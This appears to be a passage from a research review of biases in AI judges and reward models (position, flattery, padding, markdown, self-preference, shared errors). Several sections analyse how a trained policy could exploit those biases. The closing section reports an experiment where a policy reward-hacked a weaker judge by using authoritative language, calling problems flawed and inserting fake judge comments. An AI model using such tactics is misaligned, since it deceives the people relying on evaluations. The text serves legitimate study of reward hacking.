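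The direction of position bias also changes with the task. GPT-4o mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, order affected 329 of its verdicts, and in 83% of those it chose whichever answer came second both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second answer even more often in that experiment, but both models were within five points of an even split in the test by Norman and colleagues. Larger models generally show less position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found it pronounced in models below 32 billion parameters and much weaker in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, but it tested multiple-choice questions and searches through several documents, not judging.

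These experiments provide little evidence about position bias in people. In Wedgwood and colleagues' data, the human choices split almost evenly between first and second place, but only because the researchers had shuffled the recorded pairs, which produces an even split whatever order the raters originally saw.

### Flattery, padding and vagueness

A trained model controls the length, tone and layout of everything it writes, so it can use a judge's bias towards any of these in every answer. Position bias can be measured by swapping the order of two answers, but these biases are harder to measure because a longer answer, for example, may also be a better one. To address this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, edited answers to change one feature at a time.

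They studied five features: extra length, list structure, technical jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions and then rewrite each answer with more of the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to remove the feature, and they compared the two rewrites. Rewriting also changes an answer in other ways, such as making its sentences smoother. Both rewrites contain these changes, whereas comparing a rewrite with the original answer would mix them with the feature.

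Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters compared the pairs. Three people also voted on each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided the human verdict. For four of the features, the voters were online workers in the United States and Britain who had passed a test for AI work and had to justify each choice in writing. For vagueness, where most of the questions were about language processing research, three of the paper's authors voted.

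The AI judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an 80% win rate corresponds to a 1.4-point higher score, which the policy would get for validating the user's opinion and echoing the user's words. With human raters, it would get no higher score for this on average. The AI judges also favoured vague answers much more than people did, and they disagreed with the human majority most often on length and vagueness.

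The reward models had a different pattern. They chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but departed from people on other features:

| Feature added | Reward models chose it | People chose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List structure | 89.5% | About as often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Flattery | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

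A policy can't always exploit a gap between the two columns. It could with padding, since padding every answer would raise its score with these reward models and lower it with people, a clear case of reward hacking. Jargon has a similar gap, but the reward models favor it only 47.5% of the time, so it earns no bonus on average, even though people reject it four times in five. A policy would have to learn on which questions jargon raises its score. List structure has almost no gap and a very large bonus, so training against either kind of evaluator would encourage lists.

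The human figure of 50% for flattery is based on the 85 of 100 pairs that produced a clear majority, so its random error is about 11 points either way. That is too small to explain the gap with the AI judges. But the voters hardly agreed with each other. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score of 74.1% for flattery, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. This implies that only about 22% of the votes were unanimous, compared with the 25% expected if three people tossed coins. The 50% therefore looks more like indifference or guesswork than a split between people who like flattery and people who dislike it.

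The same noise makes the apparent match between people and reward models harder to interpret. They chose the flattering version at similar overall rates, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the pairs. Two unrelated evaluators that each chose the flattering version half the time would disagree on 50%.

The edits may also have changed more than the bias they were meant to test. Many of the flattery questions contained an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical work. An answer rewritten to agree with the user may therefore make a different claim about art as well as sounding warmer. For vagueness, GPT-4o made one version broad and shallow and the other narrow and deep, so a judge that values coverage could reasonably prefer the broad one. The people who rated the vague answers worse had also set out to study vagueness as a defect.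 The flattery result is better supported because outsiders cast those votes.

### Length and layout in other experiments

Studies of length bias contradict each other, mostly because they measure different things. Norman and colleagues correlated each judge's verdicts with the difference in length between the two answers. They found a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges and conclude that the length bias of earlier models has nearly disappeared.

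*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested edited answers instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 answers to nearly three times their length without adding facts, and five judges compared each expansion with the original. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. All five judges were also in the other study, where Llama's correlation was 0.001 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.003.

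For a policy, the edits are more informative because they show what happens when it pads an answer it could have left short. A correlation across ready-made answers can miss this. If many of the long answers in a benchmark ramble, a judge's preference against bad answers could cancel its preference for long ones. One weakness of the edited pairs is that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, which might therefore suit Gemini judges, but Llama favoured it most. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, and every judge preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, so the judges that reward padding can also recognise completeness. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reworded answers at greater length with the same meaning and likewise found judges of images and text more vulnerable to wordiness than to order.

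Layout had the largest effect in Soumik's experiment. The judges saw the same content as plain prose and in markdown, the code chatbots use for headings, bold and bullet points. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the bias towards markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Position bias was at most 0.04 for every judge. The test probably understates this bias, because the two answers were identical and the judges could declare a tie, which is the obvious verdict.

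People probably have a strong preference for visible structure, although the larger human samples tested lists, which aren't the same as markdown. Online workers in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* chose list structure about nine times in ten, and Movva and colleagues estimated that only 18% of raters in one dataset preferred paragraphs to lists. Soumik argues that people don't share the judges' taste for markdown. On a subset of 30 pairs, two annotators preferred it 57% of the time on average, compared with 73–97% for every judge except GPT-4o. But 30 pairs give a margin of error of about 18 points, and two annotators are too few to represent people in general.

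### Biases when one answer is better

The experiments so far compared answers that were meant to be equally good, so even a small bias could decide the verdict. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a bias overturns a correct verdict. It started with pairs in which people had marked one answer as better. Gemini 2.0 Flash then removed a feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. The table gives the percentage of each judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong.

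| Judge | Length | Formatting | Flattery | Confident tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (an older model) | 66.0 | 41.1 | 39.7 | 35.3 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 14.8 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 9.2 | 11.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 11.9 | 9.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama version (reward model) | 15.5 | 20.4 | 13.7 | 6.3 |

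Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also one of the three judges that heavily favoured flattery in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, but here flattery overturned only 8% of its correct verdicts. The two results are consistent if flattery mainly decides comparisons between similar answers and rarely makes a bad answer win. A policy can still benefit from flattery in that case, because when the answers in a GRPO group are about equally good, tie-breakers determine which ones training reinforces.

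Even the modest percentages for recent judges may overstate their bias. Across the 12 biases that Zhou and colleagues tested, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts went from right to wrong after the edits, but 291 went from wrong to right. Nearly all the edits were designed to help the worse answer, so the 291 must mostly reflect noise or side effects of the rewriting, which presumably also explain many of the 384. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, so noise and side effects could explain a much smaller share of the changes from right to wrong.

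The benchmark also undercounts any biases that other judges share with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To check that the edits hadn't changed which answer was better, the researchers had Gemini judge the rewritten pairs and discarded those where it no longer agreed with the human label. This filter also removed any pair where added length led Gemini to pick the worse answer. In the length test, 291 of 500 pairs remained.

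Two of the 12 biases depend on text outside the answers. Telling the judge that most people preferred the worse answer overturned 19.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts. Adding a phrase between the two answers that made the second look like a considered revision of the first overturned 11.9%. A trained model doesn't write the judge's instructions, but it could claim in its answer that most experts agree with it, or begin by appearing to reconsider. The experiment didn't test whether such phrases work inside an answer.

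### Quirks of one judge and tastes of many

A trained model gains more from exploiting a bias that many AI judges share than from exploiting one specific to a single judge. Exploiting a shared bias continues to earn reward after the developer changes judges, and averaging scores across a panel of judges won't remove the bias. It can also go unnoticed if the reference standard is another AI judge with the same bias.

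Formatting is the strongest candidate for a shared bias. In Soumik's test, judges from Google, Anthropic and Meta all clearly favoured markdown; GPT-4o was the exception. Zhou and colleagues found that formatting overturned at least 12% of the correct verdicts of every judge they tested, including all seven reward models. In Brown-Cohen and Kenton's debate experiments, the critic started using bold type and capital letters, as one would expect if its judge had the same bias.

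Length is a less dependable bias to use, because padding an answer helps it with Llama but slightly hurts it with Claude Sonnet 4. If a policy learned to use length from one of these judges, that habit would count against it when tested with the other. The published range for flattery covers three judges from three companies, which suggests that the bias is common among AI judges. The benchmark by Zhou and colleagues shows an effect in the same direction, though some of the changed verdicts it counts are noise.

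Newer judges resist some biases better than older ones, but not all. Padding, formatting and flattery affected GPT-3.5 Turbo far more than the recent general-purpose models. But GPT-5.4 had a larger position bias than GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points from an even split between positions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost exactly even. Repeating the same test on a judge won't reveal position bias. Norman and colleagues found that the two most position-biased judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, were also highly consistent from one run to the next.

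Researchers who test only for suspected biases can miss others. Wedgwood and colleagues instead searched for features that separated human choices from AI choices, without naming them in advance. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all favoured answers built on concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, while people leaned slightly the other way. People also gave more credit than the models did, by at least seven percentage points, to answers that framed a situation as personal growth and challenge instead of emotion and empathy. A policy can easily produce these differences in tone, and models from three companies differed from people in the same direction. However, the study used naturally occurring answers, so some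 other property that accompanies the tone could be responsible.

### What people share with AI judges

The comparison with people changes what counts as a bias. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, express an AI judge's underlying score for an answer as

$$Z_{\text{judge}} = \beta Z_{\text{people}} + \gamma^{\top} X$$

Here $Z_{\text{people}}$ is the score that human preference would give, $X$ is a list of features such as length and markdown, and $\gamma$ measures how far each feature moves the judge away from people. If bullet points impress people and the judge equally, their entry in $\gamma$ is close to zero, even if they don't improve the answer. A policy can exploit that shared bias with either evaluator, and comparing the judge with people won't reveal it.

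Older evidence hints that such shared biases are common. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human ratings on 20 datasets. On scaled ratings, every model agreed better with non-experts than with experts. The researchers speculate that non-experts and models both rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter criteria. However, the expert and non-expert averages come from different datasets, so differences between the tasks could also explain the result. If the speculation is right, AI judges share more biases with the inexpensive raters they most often replace than with experts.

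Training on human choices can also give a reward model biases that people don't have. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train their four reward models, with labels that they treat as human. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer had won 54.4% of the time, but in the edited pairs people chose the answer with jargon only 20.9% of the time. This is plausibly because jargon in ordinary answers often comes with knowledge, which raters reward, and a reward model fitted to their choices can't easily separate the two. Averaged over the five features in the edited pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was +0.36 for a reward model's verdicts and −0.12 for people's. Training on human labels therefore protects a policy better from AI judges' bias toward flattery than from their bias toward padding or vagueness.

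On present evidence, people and AI judges both favor lists, but AI judges favor flattery much more than people do. Some AI judges also favor padding much more than people do, while others don't. The human data on flattery come from a single experiment with careful raters who had to explain their ratings. Flattery might sway people more when they click quickly through hundreds of comparisons. The AI data are also limited to three judges from 2024 and 2025.

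Zhou and colleagues measured how confident tone, cited authorities and spurious detail affect AI judges, but they did not show the edited pairs to people, so we have no comparable human figures for these features, all of which a policy can control. The gap matters most for confident tone, because a policy can sound certain about anything, and a hurried human rater who can't check a claim may have little else to judge it by.

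## Does sharing training data with the judge help a model predict it?

Any policy can learn by trial and error that a judge favors lists or flattery. A policy may learn this faster if it shares an origin with the judge, for example if it was trained on text that the judge wrote.

A policy that shares an origin with its judge could get reward it hasn't earned in three ways. The judge may favour text that resembles its own, and it may overlook errors that it would also make. If the policy has the same parameters as the judge, it could also use self-simulation, working out how it would grade its own answer. Only self-simulation requires the policy to predict anything.

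### Separating self-preference from quality

Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to rate its own answers, or those of similar models, higher than they deserve. It is hard to measure because a judge that writes good answers will often choose its own even when it judges fairly.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used human votes to control for answer quality. They had GPT-4 compare its own answers with other models' answers to the same requests. GPT-4 agreed with the voters 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other model's. They treat this gap of 52 percentage points as the bias, and it was the largest among the eight models they tested.

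However, a perfect judge could produce an even larger gap. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 95% of pairs and one vote in ten is mistaken. Voters would then choose GPT-4's answer 86% of the time, close to the 88% in the data. Most of the votes against GPT-4 would be mistakes, so a perfect judge would agree with only 32% of them. It would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4, a gap of 0.67. When one model is much stronger than its rivals, this measure can't distinguish bias from noise in the votes.

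In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead compared each judge with a panel of three other models. Their score is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the panel's win rate for the same answers. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a 52.3% win rate against those of Llama-3.1-70B, while the panel gave them 54.5%, so Qwen if anything underrated itself. Without the panel, Qwen would have looked slightly biased toward its own answers, because Llama gave them 50.0%.

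Chen and colleagues found much more self-preference in small judges than in large ones. In comparisons with the same Llama model, the self-preference score was 41.7 percentage points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. Poor judging may explain some of the smaller model's score, because a judge that guesses at random picks its own answers half the time, which is far too often if they deserve to win only a few comparisons. The panel is also an imperfect reference standard, since it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs.

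Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked only at answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues measured how often a model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which it twice chose a designated answer when both answers came from other models.

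| Judge | Chose its own answer twice | Baseline | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. A judge therefore doesn't reliably favour a policy that shares its parameters.

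The baseline is meant to remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, but it can do so only partly. Since the designated answer comes from an arbitrary model, the baseline mostly measures how often the judge makes the same choice when the order of the answers changes. A judge that prefers tables and also writes many of them would still appear to favour itself. The difference between favouring itself and favouring tables hardly matters for a policy copied from that judge, because the policy writes tables too.

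A judge's self-preference matters less in training than in ranking different models, because GRPO cancels out any bonus that all the policy's answers receive equally. The policy can gain from self-preference only if it leads the judge to score some of the policy's answers higher than others.

### Recognition and familiar wording

One proposed explanation for self-preference is that judges recognise their own text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave models pairs of news summaries and asked which one they had written. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time when the alternatives came from people or two other models. After fine-tuning on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90% of the time. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference rose linearly with self-recognition.

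Panickssery and colleagues don't claim to have proved that recognition causes self-preference. They also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, and these models showed the same relationship between recognition and self-preference. When they swapped the labels that showed who had written each summary, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as their own on one set of articles, but the swap had no clear effect on the other set. Recognition was also much weaker when models were shown one summary at a time, and GPT-4 classified almost every summary as not its own, including those it had written.

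The other explanation is that judges favour familiar wording, whoever wrote it. Wataoka and colleagues measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds each next word easy to predict. For a text of $n$ words or word pieces $w_1, \dots, w_n$, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(w_t \mid \text{everything before it})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely words.

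Most of the judges Wataoka and colleagues tested chose the answer with lower perplexity more often, and this tendency was clearly stronger than in human voters for four of the six judges in the main comparison. At the same perplexity, most judges treated their own answers and other models' answers alike. Their own answers usually had lower perplexity, which could explain why judges prefer them even without recognizing them. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the highest bias score, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities. They found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models.

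A policy would gain more from a judge that favours familiar wording than from one that favours answers it recognizes as its own. The bonus for familiar wording wouldn't cancel within a GRPO group, because some of a policy's answers are more predictable than others even though they all have the same author. A policy that starts as a copy of its judge could easily earn this bonus by choosing the words it already finds most probable, so training would push its answers towards typical phrasing. This is an inference, because Wataoka and colleagues compared answers from different models, not several answers from one model.

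### Preference leakage

A model can also learn a judge's preferences by training on text written by the judge or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, call the resulting bias preference leakage. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 requests, then fine-tuned copies of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models against one another.

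Suppose GPT-4o and Gemini compare GPT-4o's student with Gemini's. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of $w$ and Gemini gives the same student $v$, that student's leakage score is

$$\frac{w - \frac{w+v}{2}}{\frac{w+v}{2}} = \frac{w - v}{w + v}$$

Li and colleagues average this score over the two students. The average was 23.6% with Mistral 7B as the student model. If the bias were symmetrical, that would mean each student got about 62% of the wins from its own judge and about 38% from the other judge.

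They then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
| --- | --- |
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had learned from the judge's answers, and reused its requests | 19.3% |
| Generator had learned from the judge's answers, with new requests | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
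| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

When a student trained on the judge's text wrote the training data for a second student, the second picked up the judge's tastes almost as strongly as the first. Learning from the judge's text, directly or through another model, mattered much more than belonging to the judge's model family. The score also rose with the share of the judge's text in the training data, and there was no clear threshold below which the effect disappeared.

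Recognition can't easily explain these results, because the judges did no better than chance at identifying their students' answers. The answers did contain traces of their teachers, since a small classifier trained to tell the three groups of students apart was right 82.4% of the time. These traces included style and layout. In a later run with Gemini 2.0 as the Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits reduced the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting habits reduced it to 9.8%. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect with Llama-3.1-8B, whose self-preference score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points when another model rewrote both answers in the same style.

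Li and colleagues also trained students on a judge's preferences between pairs of answers, instead of on answers the judge had written, and the leakage score was only 5.2%. In that experiment, at least, imitating a judge's writing brought a model closer to the judge's preferences than learning from its choices did. Developers often fine-tune models on text written by stronger models before reinforcement learning begins. If a related model then acts as judge, the policy starts out matching some of that judge's preferences.

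### Mistakes that policy and judge share

The judge may also approve a wrong answer because it holds the same mistaken belief as the policy. Suppose the policy answers yes-or-no questions and the judge has no answer key. Each of them would be wrong on 20% of the questions. If their errors are independent, the judge is wrong on 20% of the questions the policy gets wrong, so it approves 20% of the policy's errors. If both have the same error rate $p$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, that share becomes

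$$P(\text{judge approves} \mid \text{policy is wrong}) = p + \rho(1 - p)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the judge misses 60% of the policy's errors.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge approves the policy's wrong answers | 20% | 60% |
| Judge approves the policy's right answers | 80% | 90% |
| Advantage of being right | 60 points | 30 points |
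| Questions on which both are wrong | 4% | 12% |

The judge is equally accurate in both columns, but its approval is only half as informative in the second. On questions that the judge and the policy both get wrong, training does harm, because the judge rewards the policy's usual wrong answer and penalises the right one if the policy gives it.

None of this requires the policy to predict the judge. The policy gives the answer it rates as correct, and the judge agrees. The policy's own assessment is a good guide to the judge's, so in one sense it can predict the verdict very well, but it can't detect that the verdict is wrong. Deliberately exploiting an error requires information that the judge lacks. Shared mistakes therefore increase unearned reward but make deliberate exploitation harder.

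Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether real judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement overstates similarity. Their measure counts only agreement beyond what the two models' accuracies would produce by chance:

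$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

They calculated this from multiple-choice answers. They then removed the choices, had 39 models answer in their own words, and asked nine judges to mark the responses right or wrong without an answer key.

Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models also tend to resemble a capable judge, but the correlations were still 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove similarity caused the higher marks.

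When a question has several wrong answers, a judge that grades answers by comparing them with its own will approve the policy's error only if it would choose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same error, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong options.

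This 60% is a different quantity from the 60% in the worked example, but the two can be combined. If errors were independent and wrong choices random, the judge would be wrong on 20% of the questions the policy gets wrong and would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time, so it would approve about 7% of the policy's errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the judge would be wrong on 60% of those questions, and if it picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, it would approve 36% of the policy's errors. Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers as the key for marking others. These judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

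However, random choice is too low a baseline. Exam writers make wrong options tempting, so two strangers who both answer wrongly would probably also choose the same option more than a third of the time. Neither group of researchers gave the questions to people, so their results show that AI judges share mistakes with the models they assess, but not that human raters would share fewer.

### Does a judge from another family help?

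If common origin is the problem, a developer could use a judge from another company, which should reduce the preferences that a policy picks up from its judge's text. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the leakage score was close to zero when the judge and data generator belonged to different series of the same family, which suggests that leakage between unrelated models would also be small.

But Li and colleagues' score measures only differences between two judges. It was also close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged each other's students, even though each student had learned directly from one of the judges. There may have been no bias in that pairing, or the two judges may favour the same features. If they do, each would favour both students equally, and switching judges wouldn't help.

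In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) looked for shared preferences among 12 models that handle both images and text. Each model captioned 4,500 images, and every model scored every caption. The researchers adjusted for how high each judge tended to score and how well each captioner did overall. All 12 models still scored their own captions above the adjusted average.

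The four models built on Qwen also tended to favour one another, with positive scores in nine of the 12 pairings. That is only modest evidence, since 12 coin tosses produce at least nine heads about 7% of the time. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors that reuse parts of its training material. Some models favoured those from other companies; GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, for example, strongly favoured each other. Koyama and colleagues can't tell whether shared training text or similar design causes these preferences, because the companies don't disclose enough about their models.

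A combination of five judges showed much less bias than its members. GPT-4o scored its own captions 1.08 standard deviations above the adjusted average, while the combined judge scored them only 0.23 above. Combining judges would not remove any preferences that all five share.

Shared mistakes are harder to avoid by choosing a judge from a different model family. Kim and colleagues used 349 models and a second set of questions to estimate what makes two models more likely to give the same wrong answer. When both models were wrong, they would have agreed by chance about 13% of the time, because most of these questions had ten options. A typical pair from different companies with different base architectures agreed about 40% of the time. Sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. Most of the agreement beyond chance therefore remained even when the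 models had no known relation.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, a task closer to judging. They labelled 450 of the matches by hand and compared how the models' ratings differed from those labels. These differences had a correlation of about 0.65 for an average pair of models from different companies, and sharing a company made no clear difference. Part of this correlation is an artefact, because when a human label is wrong, every model appears to differ from it in the same direction. If noise in the human labels and in each model's ratings had equal variance, two unbiased models would show a correlation of 0.5.

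Both groups found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Choosing a judge from a different model family may therefore do less to avoid shared mistakes as models improve. Using a judge that resembles the policy could also limit how much the policy improves. In a related experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, and the larger models improved more when the two had made different mistakes before training.

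### Could a policy ask how it would grade itself?

A policy that shares its judge's parameters could draft an answer, grade the draft as if it were the judge, and revise it before submitting. It would need the judge's instructions, or a good guess at them, and room to reason before answering, but no special insight into itself.

The gain from having exactly the same parameters may be small. Even an identical copy of the judge can't predict its verdicts perfectly, because they vary between runs. Rerunning Arena-Hard changed about a fifth of the outcomes for individual prompts. In Wedgwood and colleagues' study, models from three different companies agreed on about 82% of the pairs. The tasks differ, but these figures suggest that an unrelated policy could predict many of a judge's verdicts from its own preferences between the same responses. Identical parameters would help most where the judge's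 verdicts are unusual, which is also where exploitable errors are likely to be.

A stronger possibility is that a model can predict its own behaviour without acting it out. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical requests, such as whether they would choose a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model's behaviour was predicted more accurately by the first model than by the second, which suggests the first had information about itself that wasn't in the records. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones.

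Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) dispute this kind of privileged access in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked 21 openly available models about grammar and likely next words, then compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to text. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. The two studies are compatible, since Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and studied different behaviour. Neither study tested whether a model can predict the grade it would give.

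Training also makes a policy less similar to a judge that began as its copy, because usually only the policy's parameters change. Binder and colleagues found that when they altered a model's behaviour, its predictions of its own behaviour changed to match. If that holds for grading, a policy that used introspection to predict the judge would predict its own current grade for an answer, not the grade the original model would give. Its predictions of the judge would get worse during training unless the rewards corrected them.

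### What models learn about people

Models learn a lot about people in training, which is a reason to doubt that AI judges are easier to predict than human raters. Their training text is largely human writing, including reviews, arguments, graded essays and votes on answers, as well as research on persuasion and on the mistakes people make when they judge in a hurry. It contains much less about how particular AI judges behave, and may contain nothing about a new one.

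Models can already use this knowledge to predict human verdicts. Lee and colleagues' labelling model, for example, matched most of the raters' confident choices without any training on those raters. A policy rated by humans therefore starts with some knowledge of how they judge, even if it has never seen their ratings.

AI judges also learn from human text. If a policy has learned that confident experts impress people, that may also be true of a judge trained on the same text. Learning from human text could also lead models to make the same mistakes as people. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like those of humans. But Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks in which language models' answers resembled one another much more than people's answers did, so models evidently have something in common beyond what they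 learn from people.

A policy can know a great deal about people without sharing their tastes, and it can use its knowledge of human weaknesses only if training or reasoning leads it to apply that knowledge to its answers. It can get reward from a related AI judge without doing this, through wording the judge finds familiar and mistakes they share. This gives the policy an advantage at the start of training that its knowledge of people may not match. The advantage could shrink or reverse if the policy reasons well about whoever is grading it.

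A direct test would have one model predict the verdicts of a human panel, an AI judge from its own family and an unrelated AI judge on the same answers. Independent checks would identify the wrong verdicts, and the comparison would count only how well the model predicted those. No model made such predictions in the experiments on self-preference and shared mistakes.

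## What happens when models are trained against AI judges and against people?

A training experiment can show whether a policy gains reward from an evaluator's mistakes without having it make explicit predictions. Researchers train the policy on one evaluator's scores, save copies along the way, and test each copy against a reference standard not used in training. While both scores rise, the policy is probably getting better at the task. If the training score keeps rising after the reference score levels off or falls, the policy is gaining reward in some other way. Training past that point is called overoptimization.

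How much we can learn from the curves depends on the reference standard. Wrong answers score badly against an answer key however well the policy presents them. A panel of people marks down only what its members dislike, so a policy that learned to flatter them would seem to improve. A second AI judge may make the same mistakes as the first, and then both curves can rise while the answers get worse.

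### Mathematics with a judge weaker than the policy

Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, for which they had an answer key. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution without seeing the key and decided whether the final answer was correct. It judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of "correct" verdicts. Averaging the verdicts removes much of the judge's noise.

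The judge itself solved 66.7% of the problems kept out of training, and the policy started slightly below that level. Training on the judge's verdicts first raised the policy's accuracy on these problems to 72.6%, then lowered it, while the policy's reward continued to rise. The same policy trained on the true answers peaked at 77.3%.

The judge also became less accurate, although its parameters never changed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answer key, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The correlation fell steadily because the policy increasingly produced solutions that the judge got wrong. A judge's measured accuracy therefore holds only for the kind of answers it was tested on, and a policy in training soon stops producing answers of that kind.

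The policy's methods were crude. It used authoritative language, relied on shortcuts, declared some problems flawed, and inserted comments written as if by the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

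A policy trained on true answers earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones, but the gap was much smaller for policies trained on the judge's verdicts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't know why. One possible explanation is that these habits of swaying the judge work on any problem, whereas a memorized answer helps with only one.

When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the policy began to exploit it sooner. Reward hacking also developed faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it judged one at a time.

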